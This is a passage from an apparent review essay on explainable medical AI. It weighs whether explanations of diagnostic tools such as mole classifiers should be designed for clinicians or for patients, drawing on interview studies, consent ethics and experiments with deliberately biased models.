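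Explanations that don't reflect the device's calculation could still pass this test. The written explanations in Xu and colleagues' mole experiment were easy to interpret and act on, but they were not based on the classifier's calculation. A strict judge could reject them because the AMA asks for an explanation of how the device arrived at its output, but a lenient judge might not notice the problem.

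### Who decides, and who answers for it

The first premise is clearly true in a dermatology clinic, where the dermatologist decides whether to cut out the mole and has to answer for a missed melanoma. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, set out both sides of the debate for intensive care. On the "yes" side, they ask how doctors can take responsibility for decisions based on models they don't fully understand.

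Responsibility doesn't always create a need for explanations, though. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands for *Clinicians' Voice*. One wondered how a doctor could feel comfortable being responsible for a decision "when it's not your own thought". But about a third said that trust comes automatically once a device has been tested, certified and approved. Doctors already treat laboratory results this way. They are responsible for what they do with a blood test, but few could explain how the analyser works.

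The AMA also doesn't want physicians held liable for every AI error. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a draft resolution for the AMA, reprints the organisation's standing policy from 2024. Under that policy, physicians who had no reason to suspect a problem with an AI tool should not be liable for its performance, and developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the misdiagnoses those systems cause.

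The larger difficulty is that many tools are now used without a clinician. The person checking her own mole at home decides for herself what to do. In Utah, according to Tyroch, a pilot project allows a company called Doctronic to renew prescriptions by AI independently. If no physician looks at a renewal, an explanation written for physicians will go unread when it could help.

Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that AMA delegates want legislation and regulation requiring autonomous tools to work at the direction of the treating physician. This position also has support outside the profession's lobby. In a 2025 review of the arguments for and against requiring explanations, Blackman found the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all unexplained medical AI.

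Such a rule would make the first premise true again wherever lawmakers could enforce it. It would do little for someone typing symptoms into a general chatbot. It would also leave open how to explain the tools people already use without a doctor, since it only covers which tools they may use.

### Who can check a reason

The rest of the argument depends on the second premise, and skin cancer clinicians tend to support it from experience. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (Partridge, 2025) reports interviews with 30 of them, mostly in Australia and New Zealand. The group included 17 dermatologists, six general practitioners with a special interest in skin cancer, and seven melanographers, who photograph patients' skin and pick out suspicious spots for a dermatologist. Twenty-five of the clinicians had used imaging tools with AI in their clinics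 or in research.

One dermatologist had expected AI to help inexperienced users most but came to believe the opposite, because a user has to be quite good to know when to ignore it. Another said that software for detecting changes in a mole between visits circles every little change, so the clinicians turn it off and compare the photographs themselves. They can do that because they know which changes matter. Three experienced melanographers had seen newer colleagues use the AI as a guide, and another said she had relied on it most when she first started.

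Beginners have the most to gain from an accurate classifier and are the least able to catch its mistakes. Some interviewees therefore thought only experts should use these tools, but many of the experts felt they didn't need them. One general practitioner who had used AI for years rarely found anything new in it.

The second premise therefore supports designing for people who could do the task without the system, rather than for clinicians in general. The AMA's 2024 policy applies the same standard, defining a qualified human as a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service without AI. (The 2025 press release refers to "physicians, and other qualified humans", so the AMA may now mean something looser.) A primary care physician who can't diagnose moles unaided wouldn't meet this definition. He is nearly a lay reader of an explanation written in dermatologists' vocabulary,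 and he has more use for the classifier than the dermatologist does. Melanographers wouldn't meet it either, because they aren't physicians, although the most experienced one in the sample had 15 years' experience.

These are clinicians' opinions about who makes mistakes, and Partridge did not measure anyone's accuracy. The general practitioners had also chosen to specialise in skin cancer, so the interviews provide little evidence about ordinary family doctors, for whom the argument is hardest to make.

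The word "only" in the premise is also too strong. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. A person doesn't need a medical degree to see that its predictions could go wrong if the hospital's visiting habits changed. Patients also know some things better than their doctors. If a list of factors includes a drug the patient stopped taking last year, she is the person most likely to notice.

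Expert knowledge can even make an explanation unnecessary. A dermatologist who doubts the label "harmless" can examine the mole under magnification, and she will usually learn more from that than from a heat map. Abgrall and colleagues argue similarly, on the "no" side of their debate, that an unexplained model that consistently outperforms clinicians may be acceptable if the clinician can verify its output independently.

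An explanation should matter more when there is nothing to examine yet, as with a warning that a patient will develop sepsis overnight. A list of the measurements behind the warning at least lets the doctor spot an obvious error in one of them. But even an expert can't check the reasons behind some forecasts. The Hypotension Prediction Index forecasts low blood pressure during surgery from the shape of the pressure wave in an artery, using variables selected from millions of candidates. Abgrall and colleagues present it as effective despite the lack of a straightforward physiological explanation. An anaesthetist given the full list of variables would have little to compare it with.

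### The clinician as translator

If the dermatologist recommends a biopsy, she can tell her patient that one edge of the mole looks irregular, that the software also flagged it, and that it may still be harmless. The patient can also ask her about things a heat map doesn't show, such as what would happen if she waited three months.

A clinician can also adapt the answer to the patient. Some clinicians Röber and colleagues interviewed pointed out that two patients with the same prediction may reasonably choose different treatments, because their wishes and beliefs aren't in the data. Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, note that under the AMA's code of ethics, physicians should judge how much information a patient can take in and tailor what they disclose. They consider this a strength, since a complete account could overwhelm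 the patient. Doctors already select information this way when they ask for consent to treatment.

But a clinician can't pass on reasons that the system never gave. If the screen shows only "melanoma" and a score, the dermatologist can still give her own reasons for the biopsy, and those are probably what the patient wants to hear. If her examination finds nothing and she is acting on the label alone, however, she can honestly say only that the software flagged the mole, that she doesn't know why, and that flags like this are right a certain share of the time. If the system also gives a plausible written explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached the label, she may repeat it and mislead the patient without knowing.

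Clinicians' own explanations aren't a perfect standard either. In a position paper with no new data, Menon and colleagues argue that physicians sometimes fill gaps with intuition, so the account they give afterwards is partly "a post-hoc narrative" that fits the decision to a valid line of reasoning. Physicians are often trying to persuade the patient, too. Abgrall and colleagues likewise observe that intuition and implicit bias can influence the decision to admit a patient to intensive care. At worst, a patient who relies on a doctor to explain an AI's output gets the doctor's reconstruction of an explanation that was itself a reconstruction.

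That is less damaging than it sounds, because the patient can question the doctor, and a second doctor can examine the same mole. But it undermines the idea that patients need only what their clinician passes on. A patient who suspects that her doctor simply followed the software can't find out whether she's right just by listening to the doctor.

The AMA doesn't go that far. Its 2024 policy would let patients request an additional review by a licensed clinician when AI influences a medical decision, and its 2025 policy puts a patient's right to transparency above a developer's wish to keep its methods secret. But the 2024 policy is oddly vague about who must be told that AI was involved. It calls for disclosure to "both physicians and/or patients", which a clinic could read as permission to tell only the physician.

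### How much detail the check needs

Röber and colleagues showed their interviewees three ways to explain a toy example. Two were a bar chart of feature attributions and a *counterfactual*, the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output. The third was a model made of short weighted rules, which a reader can follow from the inputs to the prediction.

The clinicians tended to prefer the bar chart because they could take it in at a glance. One said a reader didn't need to be a professional to understand it. The same simplicity bothered others, and one found the chart almost "not believable" as an account of a complex decision. Röber and colleagues worry that such a simple chart can hide information that would have raised doubts, particularly when the output matches what the doctor expected. The charts for the two invented intensive care models described earlier have this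 problem, since they are identical even though the models work differently.

So simplifying does have a drawback, as the fourth premise holds. But it was clinicians who asked for the simple chart. Two of them also thought a long list of rules would be too complicated to use on the spot, though rules gave others a sense of control. A clinician's lack of time limits what they can use, much as a patient's lack of training does.

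Developers can layer explanations instead of choosing a single level of detail. The first screen could show the label, the confidence score and the main factors, and a second could show the comparison group and how the factors interact. The patient could get a separate letter. Menon and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with several explanations targeted at different users instead of one comprehensive one. Abgrall and colleagues suggest a simple graphical display with fuller documentation behind it.

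Layered explanations keep the detail on a second screen, but they don't ensure that anyone reads it. A doctor will open that screen if the first one makes her suspicious. If the simple chart looks sensible beside a wrong label, she has no particular reason to look further, so she may not see the detail that might have exposed the mistake. Showing everything at once could overload her instead, and Abgrall and colleagues cite a suggestion that information overload may be one reason explanations make clinicians overconfident.

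### What clinicians ask for

In 2019, Tonekaboni and colleagues conducted the best-known early interviews, with ten clinicians familiar with AI tools. According to Röber and colleagues' summary of the results, the clinicians liked feature attributions because these drew attention to the patient characteristics that mattered for the prediction. They found similar cases less helpful, since someone has to define "similar" and patients who look alike can have very different outcomes. They also wanted to know how certain the system was about each prediction, not just its overall accuracy.

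The Dutch interviews had similar results on attributions and certainty. About half of the 11 clinicians also brought up the model's background, such as its training data, sample size and validation method. A dermatologist in Partridge's study gave a similar list, which included how the developers took and processed their images, the system's sensitivity and specificity, its limitations, and clinical validation with the dermatologist's own patients.

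| What clinicians ask for | Where the request appears | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Which characteristics of this patient counted most | Tonekaboni and colleagues; Röber and colleagues | An explanation |
| How certain the system is about this output | Tonekaboni and colleagues; Röber and colleagues | A confidence score |
| Where the training data came from and how well the system performed in tests | Röber and colleagues; Partridge | A model card |
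| A chance to judge the case before seeing the output | Partridge | A change in the order of work |

Only the first row is a request for an explanation in the strict sense. Abgrall and colleagues have similar priorities. They list ten things that clinicians must know about a model, including its purpose, the origin of its data, its performance, its limitations and how staff can report harm. The clarity of the outputs to clinicians and patients is one line under one of the ten headings. They conclude that explanations help make a system trustworthy but are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. The clinicians' requests are therefore a better argument for designing model cards for clinicians than for designing heat maps for them.

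The samples are small and probably unrepresentative. Röber and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and acknowledge that people with strong opinions about AI were more likely to agree to an interview. Several interviewees already knew the bar chart, which may be why they preferred it. Nobody in the Dutch study used any of the three explanations to make a decision about a real patient.

That last limitation matters most, because clinicians can want a tool that doesn't improve their decisions. Many of Partridge's interviewees looked at the AI's output only after they had made up their minds, and enjoyed it when the two matched. "I quite like it when AI agrees with me," said one melanographer, and another called it "a reassuring little friend in clinic". A dermatologist said that the AI offered reassurance about moles that already seemed benign, and changed only the dermatologist's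 confidence.

If the dermatologist and the classifier both mistake a melanoma for a harmless mole, their agreement gives the dermatologist false reassurance. The classifier can prevent an error only when its result differs from the clinician's and the clinician then reconsiders. Some interviewees wanted such a prompt to reconsider, and one dermatologist would have welcomed an insistent one. Another would remove a worrying mole even if the AI classified it as benign. This cautious policy is probably good for avoiding missed cancers, but a clinician who follows it won't use the AI to spare patients unnecessary surgery.

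The wish to judge the case first is more clearly connected to better decisions. One general practitioner's clinic deliberately examines every patient with a dermatoscope (a skin magnifier) before running any AI analysis. A dermatologist explained that clinicians who press the AI button first never find out what they would have thought. Examining the patient first protects the independent judgment that the second premise depends on, and it requires no explanation from the AI.

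It is harder to show that giving clinicians the explanations they want improves their decisions. A survey cited by Abgrall and colleagues found that 71% of intensive care professionals disagreed or were unsure that AI could be used reliably in their decisions, and part of the case for explanations is that they would overcome such doubts. But greater acceptance helps only if the system is reliable. Abgrall and colleagues also warn that clinicians seem to become worse at identifying and correcting a model's major errors when it comes with explanations. Testing this claim requires trials in which clinicians decide the same kinds of cases with and without explanations.

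## The case for designing for patients and lay users

Patients who rely on their clinicians for information may never learn that software was used, and people who check their own moles at home have no clinician to ask. People who want transparency tools designed for patients usually argue from consent, values, shared decisions, or the patient's ability to challenge a result. They often treat these as one argument, although each requires different information, which is rarely a heat map.

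### Consent

A doctor has to explain a proposed treatment before giving it. As Menon and colleagues describe the AMA's guidance, this means setting out the risks, benefits and alternatives in language a middle-school pupil could follow, inviting questions, and accepting a refusal.

In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2020) imagines a man with prostate cancer who could have surgery or have his doctors monitor the tumour. His doctor recommends surgery and carefully explains the risks of impotence and incontinence. She doesn't mention that she based the recommendation on an AI system's analysis of his age, tumour size and medical records. Cohen asks whether the man has given informed consent.

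Some argue that a patient cannot properly consent without knowing what part AI played in the recommendation. Their argument depends on two premises. The first is that a patient consents properly only if he has the information that a reasonable person in his position would find significant for the choice. The second is that AI's part in the recommendation is information of that kind.

Cohen doubts the second premise. A doctor also draws on "vague memories from a medical school lecture", journal articles and her last thirty patients, and nobody expects her to list them. Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, uses this comparison to argue that clinicians have no duty to disclose. He limits the claim to systems that advise a clinician and that stop learning before they go on sale. Many patients may well care whether their doctor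 used AI, but he denies that this establishes a duty to tell them. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, and the doctor would still have no duty to disclose his sexuality. He also points out that people's reluctance to take advice from algorithms is well documented, but that nobody has shown the same reluctance towards doctors who use them.

The example of the gay doctor shows that patients' preferences aren't enough to create a duty, but it doesn't show that AI is equally irrelevant. The system's accuracy bears on whether surgery is the right choice, at least if the doctor relied on it, while the doctor's sexuality does not. Justia Verdict's *Is Informed Consent Necessary When Artificial Intelligence Is Used for Patient Care* (2024) similarly argues that collaborating with a model is different from consulting a journal article.

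Whether it is different probably depends on how heavily the doctor relies on the output. If she had already decided on surgery when she glanced at the software, its output was one input among many. If she adopts its recommendations automatically, the situation is closer to another of Cohen's cases, in which a patient books a famous diagnostician and unknowingly gets a junior colleague's diagnosis.

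Cohen reviews seven common justifications for informed consent. He finds the reasons to tell patients about an AI system strongest when hospital policy or an insurer's payment rules make it hard for the doctor to overrule the system, or when the doctor has no good grounds for believing its output is correct. A regulator's review or a clinical trial could supply those grounds even if the doctor doesn't know how the system works.

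Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) see a danger in the second situation. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, they argue that a patient's agreement doesn't make a tool acceptable to use if the doctor has reason to think it is faulty. They contrast a mental health chatbot, which a patient can decline, with a sepsis alert built into the hospital's records, which neither patient nor clinician can usually switch off. Consent suits the chatbot, but the hospital has to establish that the alert works, whatever it tells patients. Hatherley likewise fears that hospitals and developers would use disclosure to shift responsibility for bad systems onto the people who agreed to them.

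This is a good objection to disclosing instead of testing, but a hospital can do both. Hatherley is also too hopeful that heat maps, one of the safeguards he prefers, can help clinicians notice when irrelevant information has influenced an output. The chest X-ray experiments by Chapagai and colleagues give little reason to expect that. Some faulty systems will also stay in use while hospitals work on them. *Race in the Machine* argues that the consent process should tell people of color when a technology that manages their health probably encodes past inequalities in care. The hospital ought to repair or withdraw such a system, but until it does, the warning is most useful to those patients.

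Consent therefore supports telling the patient that AI shaped the recommendation, how far the doctor relied on it, and what evidence there is that it works. A standard Howard Brody proposed in 1989 might require more, because it asks the doctor to in effect think aloud, in words the patient understands. Cohen notes that with an opaque system, the doctor might only have to say that she is relying on software she can't explain, and why she trusts it. Or she might have to say why the software reached its conclusion, in which case doctors using some systems could never meet the standard. Cohen also doubts that doctors meet it now, since they rarely mention the colleagues and articles they rely on.

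### Values built into the output

IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, ranked those most likely to lengthen life above those most likely to preserve its quality. Some patients would rank them the other way. A patient who doesn't know what goal a system uses to rank treatments may take the ranking for neutral medical fact, even though she may not share that goal. Hatherley traces this argument to a 2019 paper by the ethicist Rosalind McDougall.

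A simple label can contain a value judgment too, because somebody had to choose the cut-off. Suppose a mole classifier's score is a true probability $p$ of melanoma, and a patient considers a missed melanoma $R$ times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Leaving the mole alone has an expected harm of $p \times R$, and removing it has an expected harm of $(1-p) \times 1$. A biopsy is the better choice when

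$$pR>1-p,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{1}{1+R}$$

Someone who sets $R$ at 99 should have a biopsy whenever the risk is above 1%. Someone with a mole on her face, who dreads a scar, might set $R$ at 19, which puts her cut-off at 5%. (These numbers are invented.) If both have moles with a 3% risk, the first should have the biopsy and the second should not, but a classifier with one fixed cut-off gives them the same label. A heat map can't reveal this problem, because $R$ depends on the patient's preferences, which aren't in the photograph.

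The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that such systems only give advice. The doctor still discusses the options with the patient, who can say that she cares more about comfort than survival. Hatherley agrees, and adds that medical textbooks also contain values. DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses for people with diabetes, is designed to control blood sugar, even though strict control raises the risk of dangerous lows. A textbook with the same priority contains the same value judgment, and doctors don't have to tell patients which textbooks they have read.

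But Hatherley adds the condition that the clinician must know which values the system contains. This is a significant concession, because a physician who sees only the word "harmless" can't tell whether the cut-off was 1% or 5% and so can't raise it with the patient. If the model card states the cut-off and the screen shows the risk as well as the label, Di Nucci's reply works well in a clinic. The doctor can say that the program ranks treatments by survival and ask whether survival is what matters most to the patient. At home nobody asks that question, so the phone itself would have to show the goal and the cut-off.

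### Reasons to discuss

In shared decision-making, a doctor and patient look at the best evidence together and choose in light of what the patient wants. According to Hatherley, Bjerring and Busch (2021) worry that an opaque system makes this impossible, because when a patient asks why they have this condition rather than another, the doctor can answer only that the AI produced that diagnosis. The argument assumes that a shared decision needs reasons, that the system gives the doctor none, and that the doctor has none of her own.

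The last assumption is often false, since a dermatologist has her own reasons for a biopsy. The argument is much stronger for a forecast of low blood pressure, where the doctor may have little other evidence.

Hatherley's best objection is that disclosure would not help even then, because a doctor who admits to using an opaque system still can't give the reasons for its output. Hatherley concludes that either the doctor gave the output too much weight or the hospital should not have introduced the system. Someone who rejects that conclusion would have to find faithful reasons and give them to the doctor, because she is the person the patient questions. Bjerring and Busch's argument therefore supports explanations made for clinicians more than explanations made for patients.

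Cohen suggests that patients could take part more directly by changing an algorithm's inputs with their doctor. Doctors who care for very premature babies already use online calculators that estimate the chance of survival from facts such as the baby's sex, whether the mother received steroids, and whether the baby is a twin. A doctor could sit with the parents, change an uncertain fact, and see how much the estimate moves. Cohen cites evidence that people are less averse to an algorithm when they can modify it, but he worries that this could amount to handing people "a shiny toy". He also doubts that rushed doctors could do it except for the most difficult decisions. *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent* (Cohen and Slottje, 2024), a later chapter on consent law, again suggests shared decision-making as the way forward.

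Such a display is safe for exploring uncertain facts but risky for choosing treatments, because a relative who enters a lower lactate value and sees the predicted risk fall could easily take that as a reason to lower the patient's lactate.

### Grounds for a challenge

An explanation can be true without answering what the patient wanted to know. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, give the example of a patient who asks why his ultrasound scan involved an injection of contrast fluid. A technician could tell him that the fluid reflects sound waves strongly, so tissue with a lot of blood flow looks brighter, but the patient was probably asking whether somebody suspects cancer.

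Ploug and Holm think patients ask about AI results for three main reasons. Some want to know how certain the diagnosis is, which depends on how accurate the system is and why the doctor followed it. Others are surprised, perhaps because a neighbour with the same symptoms got a different diagnosis, and want to know why theirs differs. The rest are suspicious and ask who developed the system, whether it is racially biased, or whether anyone trained the staff to use it.

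The two philosophers conclude that current explanation methods rarely answer these questions. They overstate when they say that most methods describe a system in general and not its output for one patient, since Grad-CAM and Shapley values both describe single outputs. But a heat map for "melanoma" doesn't explain to a surprised patient why her mole isn't an ordinary one, and no heat map shows a suspicious patient who profits from the software.

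A suspicious patient may want more than an answer. She thinks the result is wrong and that she will suffer for it, so she has a strong interest in getting someone to review it. To do that, she has to know that AI was involved and have something definite to point to. In 2020, Ploug and Holm proposed four things that a patient should be able to contest, which would look like this for a mole:

- **The data.** Was the photograph sharp, and was it a photograph of the right mole?
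- **Bias.** Did the developers test the classifier on enough people with her skin colour, and did it do worse on them?
- **Performance.** What share of melanomas does it miss?
- **The division of labour.** Did the doctor examine the mole herself, or did she only read the label?

The developer can give all patients the same answers to questions about bias and performance, but only the clinic can tell a patient what part the doctor played, because no explanation method records whether the doctor reviewed the case.

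An explanation can help a patient with the question about data. Ploug and Holm describe a patient who learns that a certain test result matters greatly to the system but knows she never had the test. A list of the information the system used about her would reveal the mistake, even without the number of points each item added.

Hatherley objects to Ploug and Holm's stronger claim that patients may refuse any diagnosis that involves AI. Ploug and Holm argue that patients can have rational fears about AI's effect on society, such as monopolies in diagnosis. Hatherley answers that people have equally rational fears about managed care, in which insurers limit treatment to control costs, yet nobody thinks patients may opt out of it. As AI becomes part of ordinary scanners, hospitals would also have to keep a second set of machines for those who refuse.

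He is persuasive about refusing AI altogether, but a right to have a person re-examine one doubtful result is much less demanding. For a mole, it takes one appointment. Where appointments are scarce, somebody has to decide whose request is urgent, so a patient's reasons matter even though a patient may not need grounds to ask for a second opinion. "The photograph was blurred" is a better reason than "I don't trust computers", and it also helps the second doctor know what to check.

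### The double-standard objection

Many critics of explanation think all these arguments set a higher standard for software than medicine sets for people or, as in London's comparison with aspirin, for drugs. Patients accept a radiologist's word that she sees a nodule, even though she can't fully explain how she recognises one.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, review 34 publications for and against requiring explanations and find no consensus and no trend over time. They quote one reply to the comparison between unexplained AI and drugs whose mechanism is unknown. It says that a doctor may not know how lithium treats bipolar disorder, but she knows why she is prescribing it, and she would hesitate if the trials had included hardly anyone of her patient's age or ethnicity. Blackman and Veerapen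 answer that she can make the same check on an unexplained AI system by comparing her patient with the people in its training data. They seem to be right, provided that someone has published a description of those people. Their answer supports requiring a good model card, but not an explanation of each output.

Hatherley's version of the objection is that it is inconsistent to make doctors disclose that an algorithm may be biased when they don't have to disclose their own unconscious biases. Some philosophers reply that a biased algorithm is more dangerous, because its workings are hidden and clinicians grow complacent about it. Hatherley counters that clinicians, like other experts, are also prone to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgment, so they may be more likely to act on their own biases than on the algorithm's.

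Both tendencies are real, and which is stronger surely varies with the task and the clinician. In the prescribing experiment described earlier, incorrect warnings sharply increased errors, so experts' suspicion of algorithms isn't a reliable safeguard. A developer can run a classifier on thousands of photographs and report its error rate for darker skin, while very few doctors have such a figure for themselves. A flawed classifier may also make the same mistake in every clinic that buys it. Asking only developers for this measurement isn't a double standard, because they can easily make it.

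So the objection holds against explaining to patients how the software works, but not against telling them how often it is wrong. Patients already get this kind of information about drugs, since the leaflet in the box lists the side effects whether or not anyone knows how the drug works.

### People with no clinician to ask

Di Nucci's reply about values and Hatherley's case against disclosure both assume that a doctor stands between the system and the patient. But no doctor is involved when a person has an AI system assess a photo of her own mole, or when someone consults a chatbot about their health, as many people now do, and decides not to see a professional. If the only explanation uses a dermatologist's vocabulary, these users effectively have no explanation. They are already acting on these outputs, whether or not they should, and this is the practical argument for designing explanations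 for them.

The strongest objection, from the case for clinicians, is that an explanation protects only readers who can check it. Simpler wording doesn't give lay users that ability and might make a wrong label more convincing.

The objection applies to the reasons for a classification, but not to every kind of information. A person at home who can't judge whether a mole's border is irregular still benefits from knowing which conditions the classifier can't recognise, what share of melanomas it misses, and that a changing or bleeding mole needs a doctor whatever the result.

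Cohen describes a system whose output is already close to this. IDx-DR examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, and in 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed clinics to use it without a clinician interpreting the image. It gives one of two instructions, either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months. Clinic staff operate it, but a person at home could follow an instruction like that without knowing anything about retinas. The instruction is only as reliable as the result behind it, so the error rate has to come with it.

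Even short texts will be too hard for some people. Ankolekar cites figures showing that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty finding, understanding or using health information. Extra technical detail can make people give up and defer to the doctor, and at home some may defer to the app instead.

### What patients say they want

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two UK citizens' juries that considered whether the public would trade accuracy for explanations. Each jury had 18 members of the public and met for five days. Jurors compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability, and voted for the one they preferred in each of four situations. Two situations were medical (diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients), and the others came from recruitment and criminal justice.

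In the medical cases, the jurors favoured accuracy. In the other two cases, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy, partly because an explanation gives people a chance to learn and improve. That makes sense, since a rejected job applicant can use an explanation when applying again, while someone having a stroke mostly needs the right treatment quickly.

There were only 36 jurors, and none of them was deciding about their own care. The vote also forced a trade-off, so it shows what they would give up first, not that they had no interest in reasons. Attitudes may also differ between countries. Cohen reports a 2017 survey that asked more than 11,000 people whether they would let a robot perform minor surgery if studies showed that it did better than a doctor. The share who were willing ranged from 36% in the UK to 73% in Nigeria. Surgery by a robot is very different from advice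 to a doctor, but the spread is a reason not to assume that British jurors represent patients in general.

In Pew's June 2026 survey, 81% of US adults said they want to be told when AI helps to make a diagnosis. They were asking for notice, not an explanation, which is compatible with the juries' preference for accuracy. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is easy to say yes to more information in a survey, and the answers don't show what people would do with it.

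In the focus group study *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates and ethicists mostly wanted patients to be told about AI at the point of care, especially when it contributes to a diagnosis or treatment plan. But physicians feared that this would overwhelm patients and create more paperwork for themselves. One specialist in medical data asked whether a surgeon should also seek permission for the type of suture, and what should happen if the patient demanded a worse one.

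An article by Kusterbeck on the ethics of disclosure notes that some patients may not want to know at all. A clinic could ask them first, but Cohen is sceptical of this because people can't easily judge whether they want information before they know what it is. He also warns that a patient who hears too much may miss the risks that matter, or may reject a good recommendation simply because a computer was involved.

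### What a patient's version should contain

Hurley, Lang and Kostick-Quenet (2025), in *Patient Consent and The Right to Notice and Explanation of AI Systems*, distinguish three purposes for informing patients about AI: to notify them, to educate them and build trust, and to obtain consent. One sentence may be enough to notify patients but far too little to obtain their consent. The arguments above also differ in how much explanation they require.

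| Argument | What the patient should learn | What could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | That AI shaped the recommendation, how far the clinician relied on it, and the evidence that it works | A notice and a conversation |
| Values | What goal the system pursues and where its cut-off lies | A plain-language model card, or the clinician |
| Shared decisions | The clinician's reasons, including the system's if she depended on them | A conversation, supported by a faithful explanation for the clinician |
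| Contestability | Which data the system used, its known biases and error rates, who checked the result, and how to get a review | A notice, a model card and a list of inputs |
| Use without a clinician | What the system can't recognise, how often it is wrong, and what to do next | Text on the user's screen |

Ankolekar proposes that an explanation for patients state what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its main limitations, and the alternatives. Most of this is the same for every patient, so a developer or clinic can write it once and test the wording. She suggests judging the explanation by whether patients can answer questions about these points afterwards, which is a much better test than whether they received a leaflet.

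*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes an explanation for patients that should take 60 to 90 seconds of an appointment. The clinician first says in one sentence that an AI system will assist and that a human remains responsible. The patient then gets a 30-second label stating the system's purpose and main limits, including any group for whom it may work less well, such as people over 75. Anyone who wants more can open a longer explanation online. The clinician asks the patient to say in their own words what the AI adds and where it falls short, and offers a human-only review to anyone who prefers it.

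The time estimate looks optimistic for a patient who has just heard the word "melanoma". The offer of a human review is the most valuable part, but it helps little if the second doctor starts by reading the label the patient wants to challenge.

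## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

The case for writing explanations for clinicians depends on clinicians noticing when the system is wrong. A patient who asks for a human review relies on this too. Several research groups have tested whether clinicians notice by giving them AI outputs, some of them wrong, with and without explanations.

Most of these groups report how often the clinicians reached the right diagnosis overall. That figure can rise even while clinicians get worse at catching errors. If the system is right in a share $c$ of cases, overall accuracy is

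$$A=c\,a_{\text{right}}+(1-c)\,a_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $a_{\text{right}}$ is the clinicians' accuracy on the cases the system gets right, and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ is their accuracy on the rest. Take a system that is right 80% of the time (all these numbers are invented). Without explanations, clinicians score 85% on the first group of cases and 50% on the second, which makes 78% overall. Now add an explanation whose only effect is to make the system more persuasive, so that the two scores become 93% and 30%. Overall accuracy goes up to 80.4%, but clinicians now catch three errors in ten instead of five.

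Trust is another separate outcome, which researchers usually measure by asking clinicians to rate it. In the invented example, trust would presumably rise too. The researchers could truthfully report that explanations improved both accuracy and trust, even though the hospital had lost part of its protection against the system's mistakes.

### Heat maps that gave the model away

Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in JAMA in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged real cases of acute respiratory failure. Each vignette, a short case write-up, included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians made separate decisions about whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure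 and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, each clinician saw two cases without AI, then six with it, then one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the cases in each series were systematically biased, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), because the researchers had trained the models behind them to be wrong in a particular way. One model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anybody aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also got a heat map with each AI output.

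Like the mole classifier that learned to look for rulers, the biased models relied on features with no bearing on the diagnosis, such as an elderly patient's low bone density. If explanations help clinicians catch errors anywhere, they should help here, because the heat maps highlighted these irrelevant features.

Before seeing any AI output, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

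| What the clinician saw | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| The output and a heat map | +4.4 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased models. They may have recovered none, since Healthcare Dive reports that the 2.3-point improvement was not statistically significant. (The table gives 2.2 because of rounding.) Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions their patients didn't have. On a ward, an 80-year-old whose real problem is her heart might be given antibiotics.

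The result surprised Jabbour, who told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to see from the heat maps that the model was going wrong and to stop relying on it. The heat maps in this study did look different when the model was wrong, and clinicians still followed it, whereas Chapagai and colleagues found that heat maps on false alarms looked much like the ones on correct findings.

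One possible reason is that readers had to work out why the highlighted area was a problem. A hospital doctor who sees highlighting over the bones could take it as a sign that the model had accounted for the patient's frailty, a plausible factor in pneumonia. Jabbour similarly said in a University of Michigan interview that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

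The experiment's limits probably make the clinicians look worse than they are. It was an online survey of clinicians who were younger than average. They treat patients and don't specialise in reading X-rays, so radiologists might have reacted differently. Each clinician also saw only three biased cases, whereas a doctor who used the model for a month might notice that it diagnosed pneumonia in all her oldest patients.

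Taken at face value, the gains and losses imply that models without heat maps do more harm than good once they are biased in more than about one case in five. With heat maps, the break-even point is nearer one in three. The differences behind that gap are too small to rely on, so it is a weak argument for heat maps. The figures better support finding the bias before anyone installs the model, as Jabbour also recommends.

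### Reasons in a dermatologist's own terms

Heat maps may be the wrong explanation for a clinician. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* argues that a doctor who sees a highlighted patch will look for a suspicious feature inside it, find one, and assume that the system found the same thing. The paper's system instead names the feature and outlines it on the photograph.

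It also avoids the problem of reasons added afterwards, because the reasons on the screen are a step in the calculation. The network first predicts which features the lesion has, using a list that dermatologists helped compile. It then labels the lesion a melanoma if it has found at least two melanoma features.

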